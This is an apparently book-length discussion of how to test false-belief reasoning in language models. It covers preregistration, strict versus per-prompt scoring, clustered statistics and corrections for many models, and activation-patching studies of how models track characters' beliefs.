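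To test a claim about one particular model, a researcher can write twice as many stories as the pilot needs and keep half of them away from every model until the registration is public. Waiting to test the next model would not settle a claim about this one.

### What to fix in advance

A registration for a mindreading experiment should include:

- the pattern of answers that each account predicts across all conditions, and the result that would count against it;
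- every story and prompt, word for word;
- the exact model version, such as "gpt-4-0613" instead of "GPT-4", or the checkpoint and numerical precision of a downloaded model;
- the sampling settings, including the number of answers per prompt, how random they are, and whether the model may reason first;
- the rule for turning a reply into an answer, and for handling replies that fit neither option;
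- the statistical tests, their thresholds, and which comparisons are only exploratory.

The rule for handling unusable replies can change a study's result. Thomas and colleagues reran each invalid reply once, dropped it if the second attempt also failed, and excluded any model with more than half its replies invalid. In Strachan and colleagues' faux pas test, GPT-4 usually replied that the story did not give enough information. Dropping those replies as invalid would probably have produced a much higher score than counting them as wrong. Researchers should preregister their rule and report the number of unusable replies in each condition.

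With open models, the hardware matters too. *What Does a Harness Repair?* (2026), which covers four preregistered studies of a language model, specified the graphics card, its driver and the command that started the server. The plan allowed one change of card before the first replication run. If any deviation from the plan was recorded, every claim in the study would become "descriptive only". The paper recorded one and therefore gave no verdict on its hypotheses.

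That penalty is harsher than usual. Vaccaro accepts deviations that researchers disclose and justify, and also lets them make decisions in stages. For example, they may register that they will shorten the stories before the main test if a pilot model gets under 20% of the factual questions right.

### An example registration

The following example crosses what the character saw with the final verb. The thresholds are illustrative, and a team running such a study would have to justify its own.

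| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Earlier data | The team tried three layouts on 10 practice stories with OLMo 2 7B. No model has read the 60 test stories. |
| Question | Does what a character saw change the answer as much after "thinks" as after "looks for"? |
| Stories | 60 new transfer stories, attached in full. The false-belief and true-belief versions contain the same sentences. Ilse goes out before Rashid moves the stapler in one version and after it in the other. |
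| Conditions | 2 beliefs × 2 verbs × 2 container orders, or 8 prompts per story and 480 in all. The prompts end "Ilse thinks the stapler is in the" or "Ilse looks for the stapler in the". |
| Models | OLMo 2 13B and 32B without instruction training, from named checkpoints. The team will report both. |
| Settings | Next-word probabilities, one prompt per session, the same software and hardware throughout. |
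| Measure | Log odds of the start location, to base 2. The belief effect is the average after false-belief stories minus the average after true-belief stories, for each verb separately. |
| Exclusions | Before the models run, 20 people answer each version. The team drops a story if fewer than 16 of them agree with the answer key on any version. It drops nothing later. |
| Analysis | A mixed-effects model with belief, verb, their interaction and container order. The first three effects may vary from story to story. Holm correction covers six tests, three for each model. |
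| Against belief tracking | The 95% interval for the belief effect lies wholly below 1 after either verb. |
| Against fixed rules | The 95% interval for the belief effect lies wholly above 0.5 after either verb. |
| Not tested | The absence rule predicts the same answers as mindreading in these stories. |
| Deviations | The team reports every change and treats the affected results as exploratory. |

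A belief effect of 1 means that the ratio of start to end location doubles when the character misses the move. The accounts predict these effects:

| Account | After "thinks" | After "looks for" | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief tracking | at least 1 | at least 1 | small |
| Always-start, reality or a rule about the verb | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Belief tracking that "thinks" overrides | 0 | at least 1 | at least 1 |

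A precise estimate of 0.7 for the belief effect after each verb would count against both belief tracking and the fixed rules. It is useful that a result can count against all the registered explanations, because the true one may be one that nobody registered. The team should also report how often the model answers both versions of a story correctly, since log odds can shift in the right direction without changing the answer.

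### What two teams registered

Trott and colleagues registered their study in two steps. The first registration covered GPT-3 and asked whether its log odds depended on what the character knew. They wrote the second, *Can distributional semantics explain performance on the false belief task?* (2022), after learning that they did. It covers the human experiment and sets out three hypotheses:

- people's answers do not depend on what the character knows;
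- they do, but GPT-3's log odds account for the whole effect, so adding the character's knowledge to the regression explains nothing more;
- they do, and adding the character's knowledge explains more.

Trott and colleagues preregistered each hypothesis with a result that would support it, and the data supported the third. They also preregistered the rules that excluded almost half of the participants, so they could not have chosen those rules to put people ahead of GPT-3. They labelled three other analyses as exploratory: the human score with nobody excluded, a rerun in which GPT-3 produced a word freely (73.4% correct, compared with 74.5% when scored by log odds), and the comparison with smaller GPT-3 models.

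The second hypothesis would have been supported if the extra term had failed to improve the fit, but a study with too few participants could produce that result even if GPT-3 missed much of the human effect.

Pi and colleagues preregistered the first five edits in SCALPEL but not the two follow-up versions, "visualizes" and "recognizes what it says". They chose 20 answers per story after simulating how large an effect that number could detect.

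The improvement from "recognizes what is inside" is a registered result, but part of the argument about its cause rests on comparisons that Pi and colleagues designed after seeing it. The 34-point gap between "recognizes" and "visualizes" is too large to dismiss, but they could have chosen other control sentences, some of which might have scored closer to 90%. A second registration with new stories and several such verbs would test the explanation properly.

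### Scoring single prompts and whole sets

The always-start rule scores 100% on false-belief items, 0% on true-belief controls and 50% overall. Under strict scoring, a set of matched items counts only if every answer is right, so the rule scores 0%.

Under strict scoring, random errors also lower the pass rate, and the effect grows with the size of the set. If a model answers each prompt correctly with probability $p$, and its errors are independent, it passes a set of $k$ prompts with probability $p^k$.

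| Accuracy per prompt | Passes a pair | Passes a set of 16 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 25% | 0.002% |
| 90% | 81% | 18.5% |
| 95% | 90% | 44% |
| 98.2% | 96% | 75% |
| 99% | 98% | 85% |

GPT-4 passed 75% of Kosinski's tasks, each of which required correct answers to all 16 prompts. If errors were independent and equally likely on every prompt, it answered about 98.2% of the individual prompts correctly, since $0.75^{1/16} \approx 0.982$. Under the same assumption, a model with 90% accuracy would have passed only 18.5% of the tasks, so a fairly accurate model can have a low pass rate.

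The arithmetic depends on errors being independent, but real errors cluster. A model that misunderstands one plot may get several of its 16 prompts wrong and none wrong elsewhere. A 75% pass rate would mean 98.4% accuracy if every failed task contained just one error, but only 75% accuracy if the model got every prompt wrong in the tasks it failed. The 98.2% figure is therefore close to the upper limit, and GPT-4's true accuracy was probably lower. A model with 90% accuracy could likewise pass anywhere from none of the tasks to 90% of them, depending on how its errors are spread.

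A researcher with the raw answers can check for clustering by counting the errors in each failed task. If errors are independent and the model passes 75% of tasks, about 87% of the failed tasks should contain exactly one error.

Counting errors by type of story is more informative than counting passes. Suppose a model follows the absence rule and so gets the phone-call story and its reversed copy wrong in every task. It answers 14 of the 16 prompts in each task correctly (87.5%) but passes none of the tasks, because a pass requires all 16 answers to be correct. A model that makes random errors at the same rate passes about 12% of the tasks. With 40 tasks, that is 0 passes against about 5, a difference that could be hard to interpret. The error counts would separate the two models, because all of the first model's errors would be in the phone-call stories.

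### Twenty answers to each of 14 stories

For each version, Pi and colleagues collected 280 answers from GPT-4, 20 for each of 14 stories. These are not 280 independent tests of whether GPT-4 understands transparent containers. If a story is easy for GPT-4, most of its 20 answers to that story will be right, and the later ones add little information. Collecting more answers makes the score for these 14 stories more precise but gives hardly any information about how GPT-4 would do on other stories.

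*GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values in language models, gives the standard formula for the loss. If answers to the same story have a correlation of $\rho$ and there are $n$ answers per story, the variance of the average is larger than it would be for independent answers by a factor of

$$1 + \rho(n - 1)$$

Dividing 280 by this factor gives the number of independent answers that would be equally informative.

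| Correlation within a story | Factor | Equivalent independent answers |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 280 |
| 0.1 | 2.9 | 97 |
| 0.5 | 10.5 | 27 |
| 1 | 20 | 14 |

Answers about the same story are correlated, and ignoring this makes results look more certain than they are. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding by Messing that the standard errors from typical evaluation pipelines are 40 to 60% too small. One simple way to account for the correlation is to estimate uncertainty by resampling whole stories, keeping all the answers to each story together.

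A comparison between two versions of the same stories is less exposed to this problem. If a story is easy in both versions, its easiness cancels out. What remains is the possibility that the edit helps in some stories and not in others. A mixed-effects model, a regression that estimates average effects while letting stories differ, can represent both kinds of variation. For story $i$, it can be written

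$$\log\frac{P(\text{right})}{P(\text{wrong})} = a + u_i + (b + w_i)\,M$$

Here $M$ is 1 for the edited version and 0 for the original, and $b$ is the average effect of the edit. The random intercept $u_i$ is how much easier or harder story $i$ is than the average story. The random slope $w_i$ is how much the edit's effect in that story differs from $b$.

Pi and colleagues included random intercepts but no random slopes, which assumes that an edit helps equally in every story. Trott and colleagues let the effect of the character's knowledge vary between their 12 scenarios. *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (2025) recommends considering random slopes whenever a condition varies within items, as it does in both studies, and simplifying the model only if it cannot be fitted.

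Without slopes, the test of "recognizes what is inside" produced a $z$ value of 30.6 for GPT-4, which greatly overstates how confident we can be that the result would hold for new stories. The result still holds under a much cruder test based on GPT-4 improving in 13 of the 14 stories. If the edit made no difference, 13 or more stories would improve by chance less than once in 1,000 tries.

Twelve or 14 stories is a small sample for any method. *GYROval* gives about 50 clusters (here, stories) as the usual minimum for one common correction, and reports that with 11 to 20 clusters, a test with a nominal false-positive rate of 5% has an actual rate of 8 to 12%. A researcher with a fixed budget should therefore write more stories before sampling more answers to each.

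*Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) treats both items and prompt variants as random effects, that is, as samples from a larger set, because researchers want conclusions about all the items and prompts they might have used. It treats the model as a fixed effect, since researchers usually pick a model on purpose.

### Why the key test is an interaction

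Suppose that what a character saw changes one model's share of start-location answers by 50 percentage points after both "looks for" and "thinks". In a second model, it changes the share by 100 points after "looks for" and has no effect after "thinks". The first model tracks what the character saw, but with a lot of noise, while the second doesn't track it at all after "thinks". The effect averaged over the verbs is 50 points in both models, so only the interaction between belief and verb, which is the difference between the belief effects for the two verbs, distinguishes them.

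Researchers sometimes skip this test and report that an effect was significant with one verb and not with the other. That is a mistake, because two effects of almost the same size can fall on opposite sides of the significance threshold.

The interaction between the verb and the character's knowledge needs to be read together with their separate effects, because neither the always-start rule nor perfect belief tracking produces an interaction. In Trott and colleagues' study, the effect of the character's knowledge on GPT-3 was weaker after "thinks" but still significant with each verb, so "thinks" reduced GPT-3's use of what the character saw without removing it.

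The scale for measuring effects also has to be fixed beforehand. Suppose that when the character misses the object's move, the share of start-location answers rises from 50% to 73% with one verb and from 88% to 95% with the other. The effects are 23 and 7 percentage points, but they are roughly equal in log odds, because the odds rise by a factor of about 2.6 to 2.7 in both cases. A researcher who chose the scale after seeing the results could therefore choose whether to report an interaction.

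With the same number of observations in each of four conditions, the standard error of an interaction is twice that of the average belief effect. Estimating an interaction as large as the belief effect equally well therefore takes four times as much data. *evalci* (2026), a Python library for comparing evaluation results, can estimate by simulation how many items a comparison between two models needs, but a test of an interaction would need its own simulation.

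### Correcting for many models

If what the character saw has no effect on the answers of 41 models, and a researcher tests each model at the 5% level, about two will appear sensitive to it by chance. The chance of at least one false positive is 88%.

*Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning* applied the Holm-Bonferroni correction to its 41 $p$-values, one per model. In this method, the researcher ranks the $p$-values from smallest to largest. The smallest must be below 0.05/41, the next below 0.05/40, and so on, and testing stops at the first one that misses its threshold. This keeps the chance of any false alarm at or below 5%. Fourteen models passed. The Benjamini-Hochberg method is more lenient because it limits the expected share of false alarms among the models that pass. It works well for a first search for models worth studying, but Holm is a better fit for a claim about a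 named model.

Either correction must cover every test the researcher ran. *evalci* applies the correction to all pairwise comparisons between models, including those the user would prefer to leave out. With 41 models, there are 820 comparisons.

A single analysis of all the models avoids some of these problems. *Language Statistics* also fitted one mixed-effects model to all 41 language models, letting the effect of the character's knowledge vary between them, and found a reliable average effect in the right direction. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) shows that the familiar paired tests are special cases of this approach, and that clustered standard errors are too under certain conditions.

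The 41 models are not independent samples, which makes their average harder to interpret. They come from only five families and include several sizes and versions of the same model. *A validity-guided workflow* advises treating results from fewer than five independent models as essentially descriptive, and a set of five families only just meets that minimum.

### Supporting a claim of no difference

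Many arguments about mindreading depend on the claim that some detail, such as the colour of a box or the word "transparent", made no difference. A non-significant test does not support such a claim, because the study may have been too small to detect a difference. For the same reason, some of the 27 models in *Language Statistics* that did not pass the corrected test may still track the character's knowledge weakly.

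An equivalence test puts the burden of proof on the claim that there is no meaningful difference. Before collecting data, the researcher states the largest difference that would be too small to matter, say 5 percentage points. The test supports the claim only if the 90% confidence interval for the difference lies entirely between −5 and 5. An interval from −3 to 4 meets this criterion, but one from −12 to 14 is inconclusive, and the researcher needs more stories.

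Pi and colleagues' result for the phrase "that anyone can see inside of" shows why an equivalence bound should be registered in advance. GPT-4 scored 20.4% with and without the phrase. If all 560 answers are treated as independent, a rough 90% interval for the difference runs from −5.6 to 5.6 percentage points. The result would narrowly fail an equivalence test with a bound of 5 points and easily pass one with a bound of 10. The true interval could be narrower or wider, depending on how much the effect of the phrase varies between stories. Pi and colleagues did not register a bound, so the safest reading is that the phrase did not help much.

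Running the same condition twice is also a useful check. *A Calibrated Instrument* compares two samples from one model, so there can be no true difference between them. If an analysis finds one, something is wrong with the analysis.

### Registrations that cannot be repeated or cannot fail

Before Pi and colleagues could run their follow-ups on GPT-3.5, OpenAI retired the version they had used, so they have no evidence on whether "visualizes" helps GPT-3.5 as it helped GPT-4. OpenAI has also withdrawn text-davinci-002, so nobody can repeat Trott and colleagues' registered analysis on the same model. Their human participants' answers are public, though, and *Language Statistics* reused them with 41 open-weight models. Vaccaro recommends archiving every input and output of closed models.

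A registration can also be too vague to be useful. Suppose a researcher predicts that "accuracy will fall on the altered stories". A model that repeats the label will do worse on them, but so will a model that tracks beliefs if the added length causes errors. To tell these models apart, the researcher would have to predict which wrong answers the model will give and on which stories, and add an edit of equal length that leaves the belief unchanged.

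Even a precise prediction may not settle whether a language model attributes beliefs. Trott and colleagues point out that someone who thinks a model cannot do so, because it has no body or social life, will take GPT-3's success as evidence that the false-belief test is flawed. On that view, no behavioural result could settle the question, so those who hold it have no decisive prediction to preregister.

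Researchers who would accept some result as evidence against their view could register a test together. In parapsychology, for example, Kekecs's *Transparent Psi Project* describes how researchers with different expectations agreed in advance on a procedure for repeating Daryl Bem's experiments on sensing the future. The project did not reproduce Bem's effect, but the argument continued, and some disputed whether the design was a definitive test.

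Kosinski and Ullman argued in separate papers instead, and the two registered studies described above come from overlapping teams at the University of California, San Diego. Opposed researchers may have registered a joint test of mindreading in language models elsewhere, but none is known from this dispute. The trusted-friend story would be a good first test, because the true information comes before the label in Ullman's version and after it in Kosinski's. Both sides could state in advance what a current model should answer in each order and how many failures would change their minds.

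## Using matched stories to test mechanisms inside a model

Suppose two models correctly answer the questions in every story about Nadia's book. One represents where Nadia thinks the book is, and the other follows a rule with an exception added for every story so far. The first model should have an internal state that stands for Nadia's belief, however the story is worded, and changing that state should change the model's answer about where she will look.

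Researchers can look for such a state with a minimal pair. If two stories differ only in what Nadia saw, any difference between the model's internal states must come from that fact or from the words that convey it. With an open-weight model, researchers can then use activation patching to copy a state from the model's run on one story into its run on the other.

### Copying a state from one story to another

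Each layer of a model computes a list of numbers for every word or piece of a word, and the last layer's list for the final word determines what the model predicts next. Patching replaces one of these lists.

In the following example, the donor story supplies the state and the recipient story receives it:

- *Donor*: Nadia watches Tom move a coin from the jar to the tin. The right answer is "tin".
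- *Recipient*: Nadia sleeps while Tom moves a book from the box to the basket. The right answer is "box".

Both stories end "Nadia will look for it in the". The experiment then has five steps:

1. Run the donor story and save the list of numbers for every word at every layer.
2. Run the recipient story and check that the model answers "box".
3. Run the recipient story again, but replace one list, say the one for the final "the" at layer 20, with the donor's list from the same place. Let the later layers continue as usual.
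4. Record the new answer.
5. Repeat this at other layers and words, with many pairs of stories, and with donors in which Nadia also misses the move.

| New answer | What the copied state probably carried |
|---|---|
| box | Nothing that changes the answer |
| tin | The donor's finished answer |
| basket | That Nadia saw the move, or an instruction to choose the end location |

The stories use different containers so that we can tell "tin" from "basket". In the last few layers the answer will nearly always be "tin". The model has settled on a word by then, so we learn little from this answer about how it chose the word.

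If the mindreading account is correct, copying the right state at an earlier layer should produce "basket", which was not the model's answer to either story. The recency and copying accounts don't predict this. If both stories mention their start location last, a model that follows the recency rule has nothing about Nadia to transfer, so its answer should stay "box" or become the donor's last container, "jar". If the state contains only a word to be copied, the answer should be the donor's word.

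*When Models Decide and When They Bind* (2026) notes that the altered prompt, or donor, essentially defines the task in a patching experiment. If the donor changed both what Nadia saw and the order in which the containers are listed, the order alone could explain the model's new answer.

This kind of prediction failed in *Seeing, Saying, but Not Using* (2026), which tried a similar swap with two-step spatial problems. In one problem, the donor's intermediate result was 12 and the recipient's second step was to add three, so a successful swap should have produced 15, not the donor's own final answer of 11. Across 16 pairs of problems and 24 combinations of layer and position, the swap never produced the predicted answer.

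### An answer from neither story

*Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs* (2025) reports the kind of answer that "basket" represents above. Prakash, Shapira and colleagues patched Llama 3 70B, and report similar results for models with 14 billion and 405 billion parameters. In their stories, two characters each fill a container. For example, Bob fills one with beer, then Carla fills another with coffee. When asked what Carla believes her container holds, the model answers "coffee".

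The donor story reverses the order of the characters and uses new drinks, so that Carla comes first and the answer is "tea". Prakash and colleagues copied the state at the last token of the prompt, a colon. Copying it after layer 56 changed the answer to "tea" in all 80 pairs. Copying it between layers 34 and 52 consistently changed the answer to "beer", which is wrong for both stories.

They explain "beer" with a mechanism they call a lookback. While reading the story, the model labels each character, container and drink as first or second. When it reaches the question, it finds the right drink's label and uses it as a pointer, which it follows to the word a few layers later. The donor's pointer means "the first drink", which is tea in the donor story but beer in the recipient. This mechanism uses word order but doesn't follow the recency rule, because the model selects the label based on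 the character and container named in the question.

The experiment is strong evidence that the model uses a pointer, but weaker evidence that it tracks beliefs. Carla's container does hold coffee, so a model that ignored her belief and looked up the contents would give the same answer.

A second set of stories tests something closer to mindreading by stating who can observe whom. If Bob cannot observe Carla, the right answer about what he thinks her container holds is "unknown". Prakash and colleagues copied the model's internal states into this story from a donor story in which Bob can observe Carla. Copying the states of the sentence about visibility changed "unknown" to the drink, but only between layers 10 and 23. Copying the states of the question and answer tokens worked only after layer 31. Copying both sets worked from layer 10 onwards, including the layers where neither worked alone.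 This fits a lookback in which a label at the question has to match one in the sentence about visibility.

These stories vary whether a character knows something, but they don't include false beliefs. Prakash and colleagues also report the mechanism on BigToM, which includes them. They analysed only stories for which the model answered correctly, so the results don't explain its mistakes.

### A slot for the colour and a router for the question

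In their July 2026 study, Steele and colleagues asked how a model keeps a character's belief apart from the facts. They ran their main interventions on versions of Qwen 2.5, Mistral and OLMo 2 with 7 or 14 billion parameters. Every item has a colour as its answer, and there are three main kinds:

- *Belief from sight*: Anna paints a cup blue and Ben paints it red. Carol sees Anna but not Ben. What colour does Carol think the cup is?
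- *Stated belief*: Anna believes that the cup is blue. What colour does Anna think it is?
- *Belief and reality*: Anna believes that the cup is blue, but it is really red. The prompt asks for Anna's belief or the fact, or just ends "The cup is".

Steele and colleagues randomised clause order independently of the right answer, then compared accuracy between the orders. Qwen 2.5 3B got 87% of the belief-from-sight items right, but its accuracy differed by 28 percentage points depending on whether Carol had seen the first or the last painter. Pythia 2.8B answered according to whichever painter came last. The three 7-billion-parameter models they tested solved the items in either order.

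The copying check described earlier used harder items, about what one character thinks another believes. The 3-billion-parameter model scored 28% with two colours and 94% with one, but this is weak evidence that it can't do the task, because scores on these items depend heavily on the prompt. The base version of Qwen 2.5 7B scored 9%, but about 99% when the prompt took it through the two beliefs one at a time. The instruction-trained version scored 94% without this help.

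To find the relevant part of an internal state, Steele and colleagues used distributed alignment search. This method looks for a few directions in the list of numbers which, when replaced with the donor's values, change the answer to the donor's. They then tested the directions on new items. They claim to have found two components:

- A *value slot* holds the colour. Directions that controlled answers about belief also controlled answers about reality, with 87 to 95% of their usual effect in the three main models. The slot therefore seems to store "blue" without marking it as somebody's belief.
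- A *router* at the end of the question selects whose colour to read. Steele and colleagues took a state from a story in which someone believes that a different object is, say, green, and copied part of it into the bare prompt "The cup is". The answer changed from red, the real colour, to blue, the colour that Anna believes in. This happened in every case, and the answer was never green.

The router result has the same form as the "beer" and "basket" results. The copied state did not carry over the donor's colour, so the donor's answer cannot explain the change. A separate router switched answers from belief to reality. Each router had at most 16% of its usual effect when used for the other's task, below the 30% limit Steele and colleagues had set before testing Mistral and OLMo.

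A search for directions that change an answer may find some that the model doesn't normally use, so Steele and colleagues also removed the routers during ordinary runs. In OLMo 2 7B, accuracy fell from 95.6% to 0% on belief questions and from 100% to 2.2% on reality questions. Removing random directions made almost no difference. In one of the Qwen models, the router found with "believes" also worked with "reckons" and "is convinced", so it was not just detecting one verb.

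These results support the claim that the models separate what a sentence attributes to Anna from what it presents as fact. It is less clear whether they infer what Anna believes. The items used to find the routers state her belief outright, so a model only has to choose between two labelled colours. The stated-belief items contain a single colour, so a model can solve them by copying, which is the shortcut the copying check was meant to detect.

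The belief-from-sight items require an inference. When Steele and colleagues changed which painter the character had seen, the answer changed in about 99% of cases. But a rule that finds the name after "sees" and gives that painter's colour would also change its answer, whichever order the clauses came in. Steele and colleagues have not located the step that turns what the character saw into a colour, and they say their items don't test whether a model predicts actions from beliefs.

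### Tracing a wrong answer to a shortcut

An internal experiment can also support a heuristic account. You et al. had found that models often answer a question about several characters as if it named fewer of them. To test whether this was a coincidence, they blocked Gemma 4 31B and Qwen3-32B from using one paragraph of the story at a time while answering, and measured how much the probability of the original answer fell.

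When Gemma was right, hiding the paragraph that settled the full question made its answer about 18 million times less likely, while hiding a paragraph that settled only a shorter version made it less than two times less likely. When Gemma wrongly gave the answer to a shorter version, hiding that version's paragraph made the answer roughly 300,000 times less likely, and hiding the paragraph for the full question had almost no effect. Qwen showed the same pattern. The models had used the evidence for an easier question, so their wrong answers did not match that question's answer by chance.

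This doesn't mean that the models build up nested beliefs when they answer correctly. You et al. also used activation patching on questions that differed in one name. Information about that name went straight to the end of the question, with little sign of passing through the other names. The researchers caution that the models could still represent the nested beliefs somewhere in between.

### Decoded labels and side effects

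Training a probe takes less computation than patching. A probe is a small program that predicts a label, such as "Nadia has a false belief", from the model's internal states. A successful probe shows that the information is present, but the model may never use it. For example, Steele and colleagues found that a probe at the word for the colour predicted with 100% accuracy whether the colour came from the clause about belief or the clause about reality. Yet the value slot at that word controlled both kinds of answer almost equally. The probe may only have detected that "believes" came earlier in the clause.

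*Beliefs in feedback* (2026) treats such decoding as correlational evidence for the same reason, and follows it with patching. Its transformers learn to predict interacting agents, and the researchers could replace the representation of one agent's belief at a time. Mixing the old and new representations gave intermediate predictions, as expected if the model used the belief to calculate its output.

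Interventions can be hard to interpret because damaging a model can change its answers for reasons unrelated to beliefs. *Mechanist* (Wang, Fang and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment that an AI agent designed and ran on Pythia 1B. The agent gave the model a statement that James believes something false, such as that the 2026 World Cup final is in Los Angeles, and then asked about either his belief or the fact. The agent switched off attention heads, the components that move information between words.

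| Pythia 1B | Questions about the belief | Questions about the fact |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 86% | 78% |
| One "belief" head off | 34% | 71% |
| "Fact" heads off | 100% | 21% |

Switching off the first head hardly affected Pythia's prediction of ordinary text, so it did not simply break the model. But in the bottom row, Pythia had moved most of the way towards always repeating the stated belief, which would score 100% on one kind of question and 0% on the other. That row should therefore not be taken as an improvement in mindreading.

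One of Steele and colleagues' controls also failed. Adding the belief router's state to a question that already asked about belief should have changed nothing, but it disrupted some of the Qwen models' answers. They attribute this to the copied states being slightly unlike any the model normally produces. A similar side effect may explain why Kouwenhoven and colleagues' "think" vector made correct answers worse. *Causal Interventions on Continuous Variables* (2026) points out that a vector can produce the right behaviour without capturing the whole mechanism that normally produces it.

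### From one model to another

Patching requires access to a model's internal states, so outsiders cannot use it on most of the strongest systems of 2026, which are closed. Prakash and colleagues used it on a 405-billion-parameter model, which shows that it can work on large models, but a newer model that gives the same answers may use a different mechanism. *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* (2025) argues that the field has no coherent theory of when a mechanism found in one model should exist in another.

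Steele and colleagues found the value slot and the routers in all three model families, but other results varied between models. In the instruction-trained Qwen 2.5 7B, the directions found with stated beliefs had only 47% of their usual effect on beliefs characters formed by seeing, compared with 74% or more in the base models. The instruction-trained OLMo 2 7B showed no such drop. Researchers therefore have to repeat the experiment in each model they want to make a claim about.

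### Deciding whether the mechanism is mindreading

Even a well-established mechanism needs interpretation. Steele and Wen (2026) report in *One mechanism for many mental spaces* that the same kind of slot and router handles paintings, memories and hypothetical situations, so the mechanism isn't specific to minds. For example, a flower can be red in reality and purple in a portrait, much as a cup can be red in reality and blue according to Anna.

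As with the photograph control, this doesn't rule out mindreading. A separate record of where Nadia thinks the book is would still count as a simple form of mindreading, even if the model stored records of paintings in the same way, but a switch that only selected the start location would not.

Patching could help distinguish these two possibilities if researchers asked several questions after each intervention. Suppose they change a state so that the model predicts that Nadia will look in the basket instead of the box. If the state represents her belief, the model should also predict that she will tell a friend the book is in the basket, and that she will be surprised if the basket is empty. Its answers about where the book really is and where Tom will look should not change. If only the prediction about her search changes, the researchers have found a state that controls that prediction,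 not one that represents her belief.
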